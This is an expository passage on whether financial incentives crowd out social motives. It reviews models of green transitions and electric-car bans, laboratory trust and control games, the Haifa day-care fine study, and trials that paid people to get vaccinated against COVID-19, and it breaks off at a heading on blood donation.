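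The two models differ mainly in what parents or imitators notice when judging who is doing well. Hwang and Bowles include esteem, while Bar-Gill and Fershtman include only money. In Hwang and Bowles's model, a subsidy reduces the material disadvantage of Civics, who would contribute without it. In Bar-Gill and Fershtman's, it leads socially minded people to do more for those who exploit them. Neither paper estimates its model from data, so the theory alone cannot show whether a real subsidy would increase or reduce civic values.

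### Green values under elected governments

Taxes and subsidies can also affect values by changing what is for sale. In Besley and Persson's *The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (2023), consumers hold either green or materialist values, and firms use either a green or a polluting technology. Green values spread when people who hold them are better off than materialists, which depends on how many green goods they can buy. Firms adopt the green technology when they expect enough green customers.

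Each change encourages the other, so Besley and Persson find a critical share of green consumers above which green values spread to everyone without government help. Otherwise these values die out, even when a green transition would leave people better off overall. In this model, a tax on polluting goods strengthens green values in the long run by lowering the critical share, and a high enough tax makes the transition happen from any starting point.

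Elected politicians may still fail to start the transition. Hwang and Bowles let their planner set a policy for generations, but a government cannot bind its successors. Parents and firms base their decisions on the taxes they expect in the next period, which today's politicians do not set. Competing parties therefore choose the tax that best deals with today's pollution. That tax may be too low to start a transition or make it too slow.

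A grant to firms that adopt green technology avoids some of this problem, because it directly changes which goods will be available next period. If green consumers also vote for higher pollution taxes, the tax rises as their share grows, and the higher tax makes green values spread faster. Lobbying has the opposite effect when polluting firms are better organized than green ones.

*Green Transition with Dynamic Social Preferences* (Borissov and Hashimzade, 2025) shows how a similar feedback could make a tax temporary. Each household's taste for green goods has a fixed personal part and a social part, which grows when other households buy more green goods relative to polluting ones. The tax therefore only needs to raise green consumption past a tipping point, after which the social norm leads the remaining households to switch. A government that ignored the social part would set a higher tax,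 enough to convert even the least green household at once.

The government can then reduce the tax, and may be able to abolish it. For the change to last without any tax, even the least green household must prefer green goods once everyone else is buying them. But nobody in this model resents the tax. If people did, that could weaken the norm that was supposed to replace the tax.

### A temporary ban on conventional cars

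Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, include such a reaction in a model of electric car purchases. A person buys an electric car if its extra cost over a conventional car is less than the value they place on driving electric for the sake of the climate. The extra cost falls as more people drive electric, because charging stations become profitable and manufacturers can produce electric cars more cheaply in large numbers.

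Suppose that the extra cost is 3 − 4e, where e is the share of cars that are electric. An electric car costs 3 more when nobody has one and 1 less when everybody does. People's green values follow a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If everyone replaces their car each period, the share in the next period is

Φ(4e − 2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Schmelz and Bowles assume more realistically that only some people buy a car in each period, which would slow everything down.

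The share of cars that are electric stays the same from one period to the next at about 3 percent, 50 percent and 97 percent. The lowest and highest shares are stable, so adoption returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle share is a tipping point. Slightly above it, falling costs attract more buyers until the share reaches 97 percent, while slightly below it, rising costs drive the share down to 3 percent.

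Suppose a city stuck at 3 percent bans conventional cars from its center but lets owners use them elsewhere. Owners must then pay for taxis or public transport in the center, which adds 1.5 to the cost of a conventional car. Control aversion, which the same researchers found in a survey of Germans, cuts the average green value from 1 to 0.5. The net effect favors electric cars, and next period's share becomes Φ(4e − 1). Adoption rises from 3 percent to 19, 40 and then 73 percent over three periods.

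The city then lifts the ban. If green values recover immediately, the original rule applies again, and 73 percent is well above the tipping point. If the whole loss of 0.5 persists, next period's share is Φ(4e − 2.5), and adoption collapses:

| Periods after the ban ends | Electric share if values recover | Electric share if the loss persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
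| 3 | 95% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 19% |
| 5 | 97% | 4% |

If the loss persists, the share of electric cars ends below 1 percent, lower than before the ban. A longer ban would only delay the collapse, because the high stable share no longer exists. This resembles the worst case that Schmelz and Bowles describe, in which only a permanent ban can keep most cars electric.

Adoption may keep rising after the ban ends even if people's values recover only partly. If the city lifts the ban when adoption is at 73 percent, adoption keeps rising as long as no more than about 60 percent of the lost value persists. Keeping the ban for a fourth period would bring adoption to 97 percent and raise that limit to about 73 percent. Lifting the ban too early can be as damaging as a persistent loss. If angry voters forced the city to end it after two periods, with adoption at 40 percent, adoption would fall back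 to 3 percent even if everyone's values recovered at once. Schmelz and Bowles therefore want policies that can survive elections as well as work in theory.

Adoption can either reach 97 percent or collapse after the same initial loss of 0.5, so researchers need to measure persistence, meaning how much of the loss remains after the policy ends. A study one period after the ban might be too early to distinguish these outcomes. If the loss were still 0.5 in that period but halved in each later one, adoption would fall to 66 percent, as it does in the collapse, and then recover.

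While a policy is in force, people can also appear to have lost values that they still hold. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) models consumers whose morals are fixed. They judge a purchase by asking what would happen if a certain share of other people followed the same rule, so they count that share of the harm it causes. If a product does 10 units of harm and the share is one half, a consumer who faces no tax buys it only if it is worth at least 5 more to them than its price.

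The government then taxes the product by 10 and returns the revenue equally to all citizens. A consumer who knows this sees that each purchase repays the public for the harm, and buys whenever the product is worth its new price, 10 above the old one. Under separability, the product would have to be worth 15 above the old price. The consumer seems to have lost all moral concern, but that concern would return in full if the tax ended. A consumer who did not know about the refund would still buy only if the product were worth 15 above the old price. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in Canada and Switzerland which found that many residents were unaware of their carbon-tax rebates.

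## Laboratory games on why incentives weaken social motives

Whether citizens' values recover after a policy ends may depend on why the policy weakened them. Someone who resented a greedy official may feel differently once the official leaves, but someone who has learned to see a duty as a paid service may continue to see it that way. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from laboratory games, in which an experimenter can add an incentive, or change who imposes it, while keeping everything else the same.

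### What the fifty experiments can establish

For their 2012 survey, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every economics experiment they could find that allowed a test of separability. The fifty studies involved more than 26,000 people in 36 countries. Where possible, they compared participants' behavior with what separability predicts.

Many of the studies don't include that prediction, so they clearly show crowding out only when the incentive backfires. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, researchers often mistake any improvement for proof that no crowding out occurred.

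The survey lists 35 of the fifty studies mainly under crowding out and 15 under crowding in. It proposes four explanations for crowding out, and many experiments fit more than one:

| What the incentive may do | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Reveal the intentions or beliefs of whoever set it | 29% |
| Suggest what behavior suits the situation | 49% |
| Threaten people's sense of autonomy | 25% |
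| Affect which preferences people learn | 18% |
| Crowd in social preferences, for any reason | 31% |

These figures do not measure how likely a new fine is to cause crowding out. The survey has no category for experiments in which separability held, and economists have more reason to run and publish experiments where they expect a surprise. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also had no common scale for comparing the size of the effect across games.

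The division between causes is rough too. The survey distinguishes intentions from the nature of the situation by who imposed the incentive, since a fine can reveal a player's intentions only if that player imposed it. But it applies this rule inconsistently, listing Irlenbusch and Ruchala's bonus game under intentions even though the experimenters set the bonus.

### Fines that reveal greed

Fehr and Rockenbach studied a trust game in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*. Two anonymous players, an investor and a trustee, each start with 10 units of money. The investor sends the trustee any part of the 10, and the experimenter triples it. The investor also names an amount they would like back, but the trustee chooses how much to return. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns 20 of the resulting 30, both finish with 20. A selfish trustee would return nothing,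 and an investor who foresaw this would send nothing. Each pair played only once, so returning money could not earn the trustee a future reward.

In 24 pairs, the investor could not penalize the trustee. In another 45, the investor could threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than requested. The investor would not receive the fine. A selfish trustee might return up to 4 units to avoid it, so under separability the threat should have increased returns or left them unchanged.

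| | No fine available | Investor threatened a fine | Investor declined to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Investor sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Trustee returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of tripled sum returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final money | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened a fine finished with less than the 10 units they started with. They had also sent less than those who declined to threaten, but Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that the threat reduced returns by 4.6 units even when the amounts sent and requested are held constant.

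Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because trustees rewarded investors who chose not to threaten a fine. Compared with trustees in the game without fines, threatened trustees returned a share about 10 percentage points lower, and trustees whose investor declined to threaten returned a share 7 points higher. Threatening a fine cost investors a lot, but those who had the option still finished with 10.7 units on average, close to the 11.3 for those who did not.

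The damage also depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two thirds of the tripled sum leaves both players with the same amount. When investors asked for no more than that, returns were 35 percent with the threat and 43 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, the threat lowered returns from 60 to 22 percent, and nearly half of the threatened trustees returned nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that trustees react against a sanction that serves an unfair aim.

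Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that a large request is also expensive to meet, so a selfish trustee might prefer to return nothing and pay the fine. That could explain why the threat of a fine failed to enforce large requests, but not why trustees returned so much more when investors made such requests without the threat.

The intentions account does not fully explain the results of a game that Daniel Houser and colleagues ran with 532 American students. In some pairs the investor chose whether to impose the fine, and in others the investor had no say. When the request was large relative to the fine, the fine lowered returns in both cases. Houser and colleagues concluded that trustees treated the fine as the price of acting selfishly. A fine can therefore lower returns even when it does not reflect greedy intentions, though such intentions may make the effect worse.

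Fehr and Rockenbach also tested whether investors threatened fines because they failed to foresee how trustees would react. They showed 50 new investors how earlier trustees had behaved with and without the threat. Thirty-four still chose to threaten a fine, about the same proportion as before. The researchers attribute this to a desire to punish cheats. Officials who know about crowding out might likewise keep a counterproductive fine because they think offenders deserve it.

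### Fines that change how people see the situation

An incentive can also suggest that self-interest is normal in a situation. Abigail Barr, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared generosity with and without fines in fifteen societies, including hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, factory workers in Ghana and students in the United States. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. In a second version, an onlooker sees the division and can pay to fine the divider.

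When an onlooker could fine them, dividers gave significantly more in only two of the fifteen societies and significantly less in four, even though onlookers imposed fines in 30 percent of cases. In Accra, Ghana's capital, onlookers fined 41 percent of the divisions, but dividers gave 30 percent less than in the game without an onlooker.

Adding an onlooker also changed what predicted generosity. Muslims and Christians gave 23 percent more than people who belonged to no world religion when there was no onlooker, but this difference shrank to 7 percent of its former size when there was one. Among people with similar income and wealth, the number of children made little difference without an onlooker, but those with more children gave substantially less when one was present. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes infer that the possibility of a fine made religious teaching seem irrelevant and economic need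 seem more relevant.

This is better evidence of a change in motives than lower giving alone would be. But everyone played the dictator game first, then a bargaining game, and the version with fines last, so practice, fatigue or the experience of bargaining could account for some of the difference.

In another trust game, brain scans showed that when investors threatened sanctions, trustees had less activity in areas researchers associate with social rewards and more in an area associated with weighing costs and benefits. This is consistent with trustees becoming more calculating, but each brain area has several functions, so the scans are an uncertain guide to what they were thinking.

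Some apparent changes in motive are changes in belief. Players become less generous when an experimenter calls a bargaining game an "exchange" between "buyers" and "sellers", but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that in some experiments such labels seem to have changed what players expected others to do, not what they cared about. This explanation works less well for the dictator game, because the recipient makes no move to predict.

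### Minimum requirements and autonomy

A rule can weaken people's motives even if it carries no fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had Swiss students play principals and agents, roles similar to employer and employee. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum level of production or leave the choice open. The agent then decided how much to produce, at a cost to the agent and a benefit to the principal. The experimenters set the minimum low, medium or high for different groups, so the principal decided only whether to impose it.

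Principals who imposed the low minimum earned half as much as those who left agents free to choose, and those who imposed the medium minimum earned a third less. More than half of the agents who faced a minimum produced no more than it required. A principal who expected selfish agents should always impose the minimum, because such agents would produce nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum otherwise. Fewer than a third of principals in the low and medium groups imposed it, apparently because the rest foresaw how agents would react.

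The game doesn't isolate the wish for autonomy, because most agents who reacted badly to the minimum said they took it as a sign of distrust. They were right, since principals who imposed a minimum did expect less from their agents. The agents then confirmed those expectations by producing only what was required. Workplaces with similar people could therefore settle into either trust and high production or control and low production.

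An experiment with children under two makes distrust a less likely explanation. The children readily helped an adult retrieve an out-of-reach object, but they helped 40 percent less after receiving toys as rewards. A toy doesn't suggest that the adult thinks badly of the child. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the reward turned a free act into compliance, though the children may simply have come to expect a toy.

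Later experiments cast doubt on how large the effect of control is. One team repeated the low and medium conditions of the control game three times, with 364 students in total, and got results that largely conflicted with the original. Control still had hidden costs, but they were mostly small. The team also repeated a questionnaire from the original study, which asked people how motivated they would be in imagined work situations. These answers resembled the original ones, so people's predictions of how control would affect them may be a poor guide to their actual behavior.

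The effect also depends on who is subject to the control and who imposes it. Another experiment reproduced the hidden cost in a game with informal agreements, but the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite a version in which agents imposed the controls themselves and did not react negatively. A law that binds everyone, including the people who passed it, may therefore provoke less resistance than a rule one person imposes on another.

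### Effects that outlast the incentive

The survey's remaining explanation is that incentives affect which preferences people learn. It rests on experiments in which behavior stayed different after the incentive ended. In one Australian public goods game, experimenters imposed a minimum contribution for four rounds. After they removed it, players contributed 20 percent less than they had before the minimum. However, contributions in such games often fall with repetition, so a convincing test needs a comparison group that plays for just as long without the incentive.

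*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments with 500 students in Switzerland that included such groups. A principal offers an agent a wage and asks for a level of effort between 1 and 20. An agent who accepts receives the wage and chooses how hard to work. Each unit of effort is worth 35 to the principal, and each unit after the first costs the agent 7. Their combined earnings are highest at an effort of 20, but a selfish agent chooses 1 whatever the wage.

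This arrangement is a trust contract. An incentive contract adds a fine of up to 80 for falling short of the requested effort, or a bonus of up to 80 for reaching it. Reaching an effort of 12 costs the agent 77, and reaching 13 costs 84, so incentives alone can enforce at most 12, and any effort above that depends on goodwill.

In the simplest comparison, some students had ten rounds of incentive contracts followed by ten of trust contracts, with a random partner each time. The comparison group had trust contracts throughout. Average effort was 6.3 under the incentives, against 4.5 in the comparison group. In the ten rounds after the incentives ended, it was only 1.8, against 4.2. The incentives therefore reduced effort afterward by more than they had raised it while they lasted.

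| Experience before the last trust contracts | Effort afterwards | Effort with trust contracts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives, changing partners | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Trust, then incentives, changing partners | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Trust, then incentives, same partner | 12.6 | 16.9 |

Students who had changing partners and began with trust contracts showed no statistically significant lasting crowding out. Early experience of cooperation may have protected them, but the evidence for this is weak. Their average effort before the incentives was 5.3, compared with 4.5 in the comparison group at the same stage, so their fall to 3.0 was steeper than it appears in the table.

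Pairs who stayed together lost the most effort in absolute terms, but their loss was only about a quarter of the comparison group's effort, compared with more than half in the first row. Their effort did not fall below its level before the incentives, but they missed the further growth in cooperation that the comparison pairs achieved. Gächter, Kessler and Königstein (2008) concluded in an early draft of the study, *Performance Incentives and the Dynamics of Voluntary Cooperation*, that incentives did no lasting harm in repeated relationships, but the published version reverses that conclusion.

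Most of the lasting loss occurred because principals offered lower wages after the incentive contracts ended. Agents who still gave more than the minimum responded to wages much as agents in the comparison groups did. Agents were clearly more likely to choose the minimum at a given wage only in the first row. Principals seem to have learned to expect less, and agents then responded to the lower wages with lower effort.

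This makes the study good evidence of lasting crowding out, but weaker evidence that incentives change what people value. The difference affects what a planner should do afterwards, because seeing others cooperate may restore people's lost trust in one another but would help much less if they no longer care about cooperating.

### Rewards that make a good deed less admirable

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered a rival explanation in 2006, in which preferences never change. People want others to think well of them, and a good deed shows that they are generous. A reward makes the deed weaker evidence of generosity, because observers can no longer tell whether the person did it for the money. Hwang and Bowles use the same idea in their model of esteem and upbringing.

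In an invented example, a charity asks 100 employees to give up a Saturday morning. Twenty are generous and always go. Forty lose 2 units each by giving up the morning, and go only if the gain in reputation makes up for it. Thirty go only for money, and ten never go. Colleagues can't tell the types apart, so they judge everyone who goes by the mix of people there. The reputation from going is worth 9 times the difference between the share of attendees who are generous and the share who came for money.

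Without payment, the 20 generous people and the 40 reputation seekers go. Because a third of those who go are generous, the reputation gained by going is worth 3, which is more than the value of the morning they give up. The charity then offers a payment of 1, which attracts the 30 people who want money. They outnumber the generous, so going now harms a person's reputation. The payment does not make up for this harm, and all 40 reputation seekers stay home. Attendance falls from 60 to 50, although nobody's preferences have changed.

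If nobody could see who went, the forty would stay home whether or not there was a payment, and the payment would raise attendance from 20 to 50. The theory therefore predicts that rewards work better in private than in public. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found this pattern among 161 American students who performed a task to raise money for charity. Paying the students increased their effort when they worked privately and reduced it when others could see their donations to a good cause. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Knowles Myers found that small payments led volunteer firefighters who cared little about their image to attend more fires, but had no effect on those who cared about it.

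Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count such results as failures of separability. But if reputation is the cause, a government could avoid the problem by paying people discreetly, without having to repair anyone's values. Reputation cannot easily explain the results of Fehr and Rockenbach, whose trustees were anonymous, unless people also care about what they learn about themselves from their choices.

### From players to citizens

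The main advantage of laboratory games is a degree of control that governments rarely have. Experimenters can hide players' identities to remove concerns about reputation, or withdraw an incentive while a comparison group continues without one.

However, people in a laboratory know that researchers are studying them, and this may change how they behave. In a typical dictator game, more than 60 percent of players give something to an anonymous stranger, and the average gift is a fifth of the money. Outside the laboratory, few people give a passerby a fifth of the cash in their wallet. In one experiment, people who said they had never donated to charity gave 65 percent of their money to a charity.

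Behavior in games nevertheless predicts some behavior outside the laboratory. Fishers in northeastern Brazil catch shrimp in traps with holes that let young shrimp escape. Larger holes preserve the stock for everyone but reduce the fisher's own catch. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that fishers who were more cooperative in a public goods game, and more patient in another test, cut larger holes. In Ethiopia, groups of herders planted more trees in their shared forests if more of their members were conditional cooperators, meaning people who contribute more to a public good when others do.

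These studies suggest that games measure social preferences that matter in ordinary life. They don't show that an incentive that weakens those preferences in a game would also weaken them elsewhere, because neither study tested an incentive in both settings.

Governments also differ from the people who impose incentives in these games. The investor in the trust game gains from what the trustee returns, whereas a government can spend the proceeds of a fine on something citizens want. Citizens may have voted for the government or heard its reasons for the incentive, while players usually encounter an incentive without any public debate.

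People in different countries may also react to the same incentive in opposite ways. Iris Bohnet and colleagues let investors in a trust game reduce the payoff of a trustee who betrayed them. With this option, more Saudi investors trusted their partner, but fewer American investors did.

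## Field experiments with fines and payments

In the best-known field experiment on crowding out, conducted in Haifa, Israel, in 1998, some day-care centers began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Later experiments in which people were paid to get vaccinated or give blood have mostly found no crowding out.

### The Haifa day-care fine

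Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups at ten private day-care centers for 20 weeks. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. Parents rarely came after 4:30. Their contract specified the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six of the ten centers, chosen at random, posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centers never introduced a fine. Parents paid the fine with their monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The money went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed behind got nothing extra. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so the fine was close to the market price of half an hour's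 care. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

| Late pick-ups per center per week | Six centers with a fine | Four centers without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the fined centers, from about 5 percent of pick-ups to about 12 percent, based on about 34 children per center. The increase built up over several weeks and then leveled off. After the fine ended, lateness hardly changed from its level in the fine's last weeks. It was higher than the average for all twelve weeks of the fine, 16.4 late pick-ups per center per week, because that average includes the early weeks, when lateness was still climbing.

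Ten centers is a small sample, and Gneezy and Rustichini had dropped two others because their records were incomplete. But one or two unusual centers cannot explain the result, because late pick-ups rose by at least 5.75 a week at every fined center between the first four weeks and the last four, and did not rise at any of the others. If the fine had made no difference, choosing six of the ten centers at random would produce this split only once in 210 times.

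### What the fine may have changed

Lateness rose when the fine made it more expensive, so the fine must have changed something besides the cost of being late, though not necessarily parents' values. Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and conclude that their data cannot refute either.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, they did not know how a manager would react to repeated lateness, and she might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game with two kinds of owner. A strict owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine. Parents who don't know which kind they face limit their lateness so as not to provoke either. A fine reveals that the owner is mild, and since the extra time is worth more to parents than the fine, they then come as late as they like. Dropping the fine does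 not make the owner look strict again, so they continue to come late.

This account explains all three stages of the experiment by assuming that parents are selfish and that their preferences never change. It also fits the gradual rise in lateness, since parents may have been testing how much the centers would tolerate.

The other explanation, which gave the paper its title, involves social norms. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they wanted without guilt. But this doesn't explain why parents didn't go back to treating the teacher's time as a kindness when the fine ended and it was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They doubt that four weeks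 without the fine was too short for restraint to return, because parents had changed their behavior within two or three weeks when the fine began.

They also raise a third possibility, that the fine moved six centers from punctuality to lateness. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two, so once several parents are late on the same day, another parent has less reason to hurry. A center could therefore settle into either pattern.

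A manager who wants to repair the damage needs to know which explanation is right. If parents learned that the owner was lenient, a credible threat to expel children who are persistently picked up late should work. If they learned to see the teacher's time as for sale, the manager would have to persuade them that it is a favor. Only the second explanation involves endogenous preferences.

### The follow-up and an attempt to reproduce the result online

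The Haifa day-care study soon became a standard example, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, used it to illustrate his complaint that behavioral economists accept appealing results without enough criticism.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a repeat of the experiment that adopted some of Rubinstein's suggestions. For instance, the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them to ask about it. The study again covered ten centers, six of them with a fine of 10 shekels, but it lasted 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose in the fined centers and stayed constant in the others. In the fined centers, lateness was higher in the three weeks after the fine than during it, a statistically significant difference. As in the first study, though, the average for the fine period may include weeks in which lateness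 was still rising.

The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. In the models of crowding out discussed earlier, people with strong values have the most to lose, so one might expect the biggest change among parents who had tried hardest to be on time. However, some parents may have been punctual because they worked nearby, and a fine would give them no reason to come late. We therefore cannot tell from the data on families whether the fine changed values or information.

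The follow-up makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But the same two researchers ran it in the same country with the same fine, and described it only in a short unpublished report. They date the start of the fine to the fourth week in one place and the fifth in another, and the more detailed analysis they promised does not seem to have entered the debate.

In 2020, another team tried to reproduce the effect with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations. They recruited people online, asked them to imagine being parents at a day-care center, and randomly assigned them to different conditions, including two kinds of fine. People said they would be late less often with a fine, and expected others to react the same way. When the imaginary fine ended, their answers returned to their original levels. The fine did little to weaken the social reasons they gave for being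 on time. A second survey, about reporting income to the tax authority, produced similar results.

These answers count against the idea that people automatically see any fine as a price. If merely mentioning a fine made lateness feel acceptable, people's stated reasons should have shown some sign of it. But the surveys cannot refute the finding that lateness rose in Haifa, or the explanation based on information. Parents in Haifa had weeks to learn that they faced nothing worse than a fine. Someone reading a vignette isn't running late from a meeting and has no manager to test. They can only predict what they would do, and most people predict that a fine will work, as the managers of a real day-care center probably would have.

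### Paying people to get vaccinated

Vaccination against COVID-19 let researchers measure both behavior and values after a payment. Critics such as the philosopher Michael Sandel had warned that paying people for such acts would erode their sense of obligation. Payment might also make people suspicious, since they usually expect to be paid for something unpleasant or risky.

Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, tested these warnings on 5,019 people in Sweden. Between May and July 2021, researchers had offered 1,131 of them 200 kronor, about $24, to take a first dose within 30 days. The other 3,888 received no offer. The payment raised first-dose uptake by 4 percentage points, from about 72 to 76 percent.

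Schneider and colleagues then checked whether the payment had harmed people's later behavior or attitudes. They used official records to see who took the second dose, for which nobody was paid, and surveyed participants in January and June 2022. They asked about third doses, flu shots and blood donations, and about whether people felt a moral duty to get vaccinated, trusted those who provided the vaccine, or had felt forced into their decision. They also let people donate money to organizations that promote vaccination. Across all 21 outcomes, the payment's estimated effects were slightly positive or slightly negative, and their average was very close to zero. The estimated effect on the sense of civic duty was 0.001 standard deviations.

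For every outcome, the researchers could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), which is conventionally called a small effect. But for a yes-or-no choice that half of people make, 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points, more than twice the gain in first doses, so a loss of that size would be a serious problem. Most of the estimates are more precise than this. For the second dose, the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about half a percentage point. For the third dose, where they relied on what people reported, they could not rule out a fall of nearly 5 points.

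These results are good evidence against endogenous change, because the surveys took place long after the offer had expired. They are weaker evidence about state-dependent preferences, which would have recovered by then. The 4-point gain also cannot show whether people's sense of duty weakened while the offer was open, because nobody knows how many would have responded to 200 kronor if their values had stayed the same.

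The trial was also limited because participants knew they were in a study, and an offer of money from a government program might send a different message. To check this, Schneider and colleagues told some of another 1,001 Swedes that researchers had helped to run the payment scheme and told the rest that the Public Health Agency had helped to run it. They found no difference in attitudes. They also surveyed 3,062 people in twelve American states that had introduced payments or lotteries for vaccination. Because 62 percent had never heard of their state's program, the researchers told a random half about it and compared the two groups about five days later. Those told about the program were no less willing to take another dose and no less trusting of their state government. Their sense of civic duty was, if anything, slightly stronger. But reading a paragraph about a program that most people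 had missed is a much weaker form of exposure than living through one.

### Lasting gains and misleading intentions

A later trial tested whether payments permanently increase vaccination or only persuade people to get vaccinated sooner. *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reported on 5,324 Swedes who had already had two doses, and *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis. In early 2022, the researchers encouraged all participants to get a third dose within 30 days. They offered some people about $20 for doing so, and offered other groups a 1 percent chance of $2,000, a $20 donation to Save the Children, or a choice among the three. They then followed all participants in the national vaccination records for 22 months.

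At the time of the offer, the researchers had also asked people whether they intended to get the dose. The table shows the difference from the group with no incentive, in percentage points.

| Offer | Said they intended to | Vaccinated within 30 days | Vaccinated within 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | +2.5 | +13.0 | +8.6 |
| 1% chance of $2,000 | −0.5 | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| $20 to charity | −4.0 | +4.7 | +0.6 |
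| Choice of the three | +3.3 | +10.9 | +6.8 |

Without an incentive, 32 percent took the dose within 30 days and 54 percent within 22 months. About two thirds of the gain from the $20 payment lasted, so the payment did much more than speed up vaccinations. The donation to charity had no lasting effect, although it might seem the offer least likely to offend anyone's values.

The payments also had no detectable effect on uptake of the fourth dose, for which nobody received anything. In the group with no incentive, 9.5 percent took it. The estimated effect across the four offers was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points. This can't rule out a fall in uptake of about a fifth, which would not be trivial but would be small next to the 8.6-point gain in third doses.

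The first column of the table is also relevant to the day-care vignettes. The charity donation lowered people's stated intentions to get the dose and the lottery left them unchanged, yet both increased vaccination in the first month. Intentions did predict behavior. In the group with no incentive, people who intended to get the dose were 35 percentage points more likely to do so within 30 days than people who did not. But the payments made people more likely to act on their intentions, and a question about intentions cannot measure that effect. If people misjudge their own response to a simple payment, we have no reason to trust their predictions about an imaginary fine any more.

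### Evidence that payments can create suspicion

In the University of Stirling's *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust*, the economist David Comerford objects that most people had made up their minds about the vaccine by the time of the Swedish trials. When the first trial began, millions of Europeans had been vaccinated, and newspapers had covered the possible side effects in detail. People could learn little about the vaccine's safety from an offer of 200 kronor. The American programs also began months after vaccination did. If a government offered payment for taking a vaccine that regulators had approved the week before, people might well conclude that it was dangerous.

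Comerford does not dispute the results, and draws on them to suggest that a government could first offer a new vaccine without paying people to take it. Once trust had built up, it could introduce payments to persuade those still holding out.

Those who hold out may be the people most inclined to distrust a payment. Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, surveyed 513 adults in Los Angeles County who had not been vaccinated and did not firmly intend to be. They asked a random half whether they would consider getting the vaccine that week at no cost, and 25 percent said yes. They asked the other half whether they would do it for $500, then for $100, then for $50, and finally for no payment:

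| Question | Willing to consider it |
|---|---|
| Free vaccine, payment never mentioned | 25% |
| $500 | 43% |
| $100 | 19% |
| $50 | 13% |
| No payment, after the questions above | 11% |

Under separability, the first and last rows should match, because the vaccine is free in both. Huynh and colleagues conclude that the idea of payment put off 14 percent of the sample. People who had heard about payments were also more likely to call the vaccine unsafe (50 percent versus 41) and to deny that people have a responsibility to get vaccinated (59 percent versus 49).

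The order of the questions makes this conclusion doubtful. Someone who has just considered $500 may refuse to do it for nothing because that now looks like a bad deal, or because they hope the offer will come back. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of mentioning money from the effect of starting with such a large sum. The same problem affects the answers about $100 and $50. The lower opinion of the vaccine's safety is harder to explain as bargaining, although people who have just refused several times may look for a justification. A cleaner experiment would ask each person about only one amount. All of these answers are also about intentions, so they share the weakness that the Swedish records revealed.

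Even so, other researchers have encountered the same suspicion. Almost all the Black and Latinx Americans interviewed for *Incentivizing Immunity* opposed cash prizes for vaccination, and some said the money made them more wary. Seitz, Shimizutani and Yamada found that cash offers reduced people's stated intention to get vaccinated by up to 22 percent in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, but had no meaningful effect in Tajikistan. Most respondents disapproved of such payments, especially where the offers reduced intentions the most.

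Evidence on what hesitant people do is less alarming, though not encouraging. In *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*, Chang, Jacobson and colleagues randomly offered $10 or $50 to unvaccinated members of an American health plan for people on low incomes. The money did not increase vaccination, perhaps because it was too little or because suspicion offset its appeal. In reviews cited in *Policy makers believe money motivates more than it does*, payments for COVID-19 vaccination had a small positive effect on average, no effect in many studies and a negative effect in a few, which suggests that the Swedish results were better than most.

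### Blood donation

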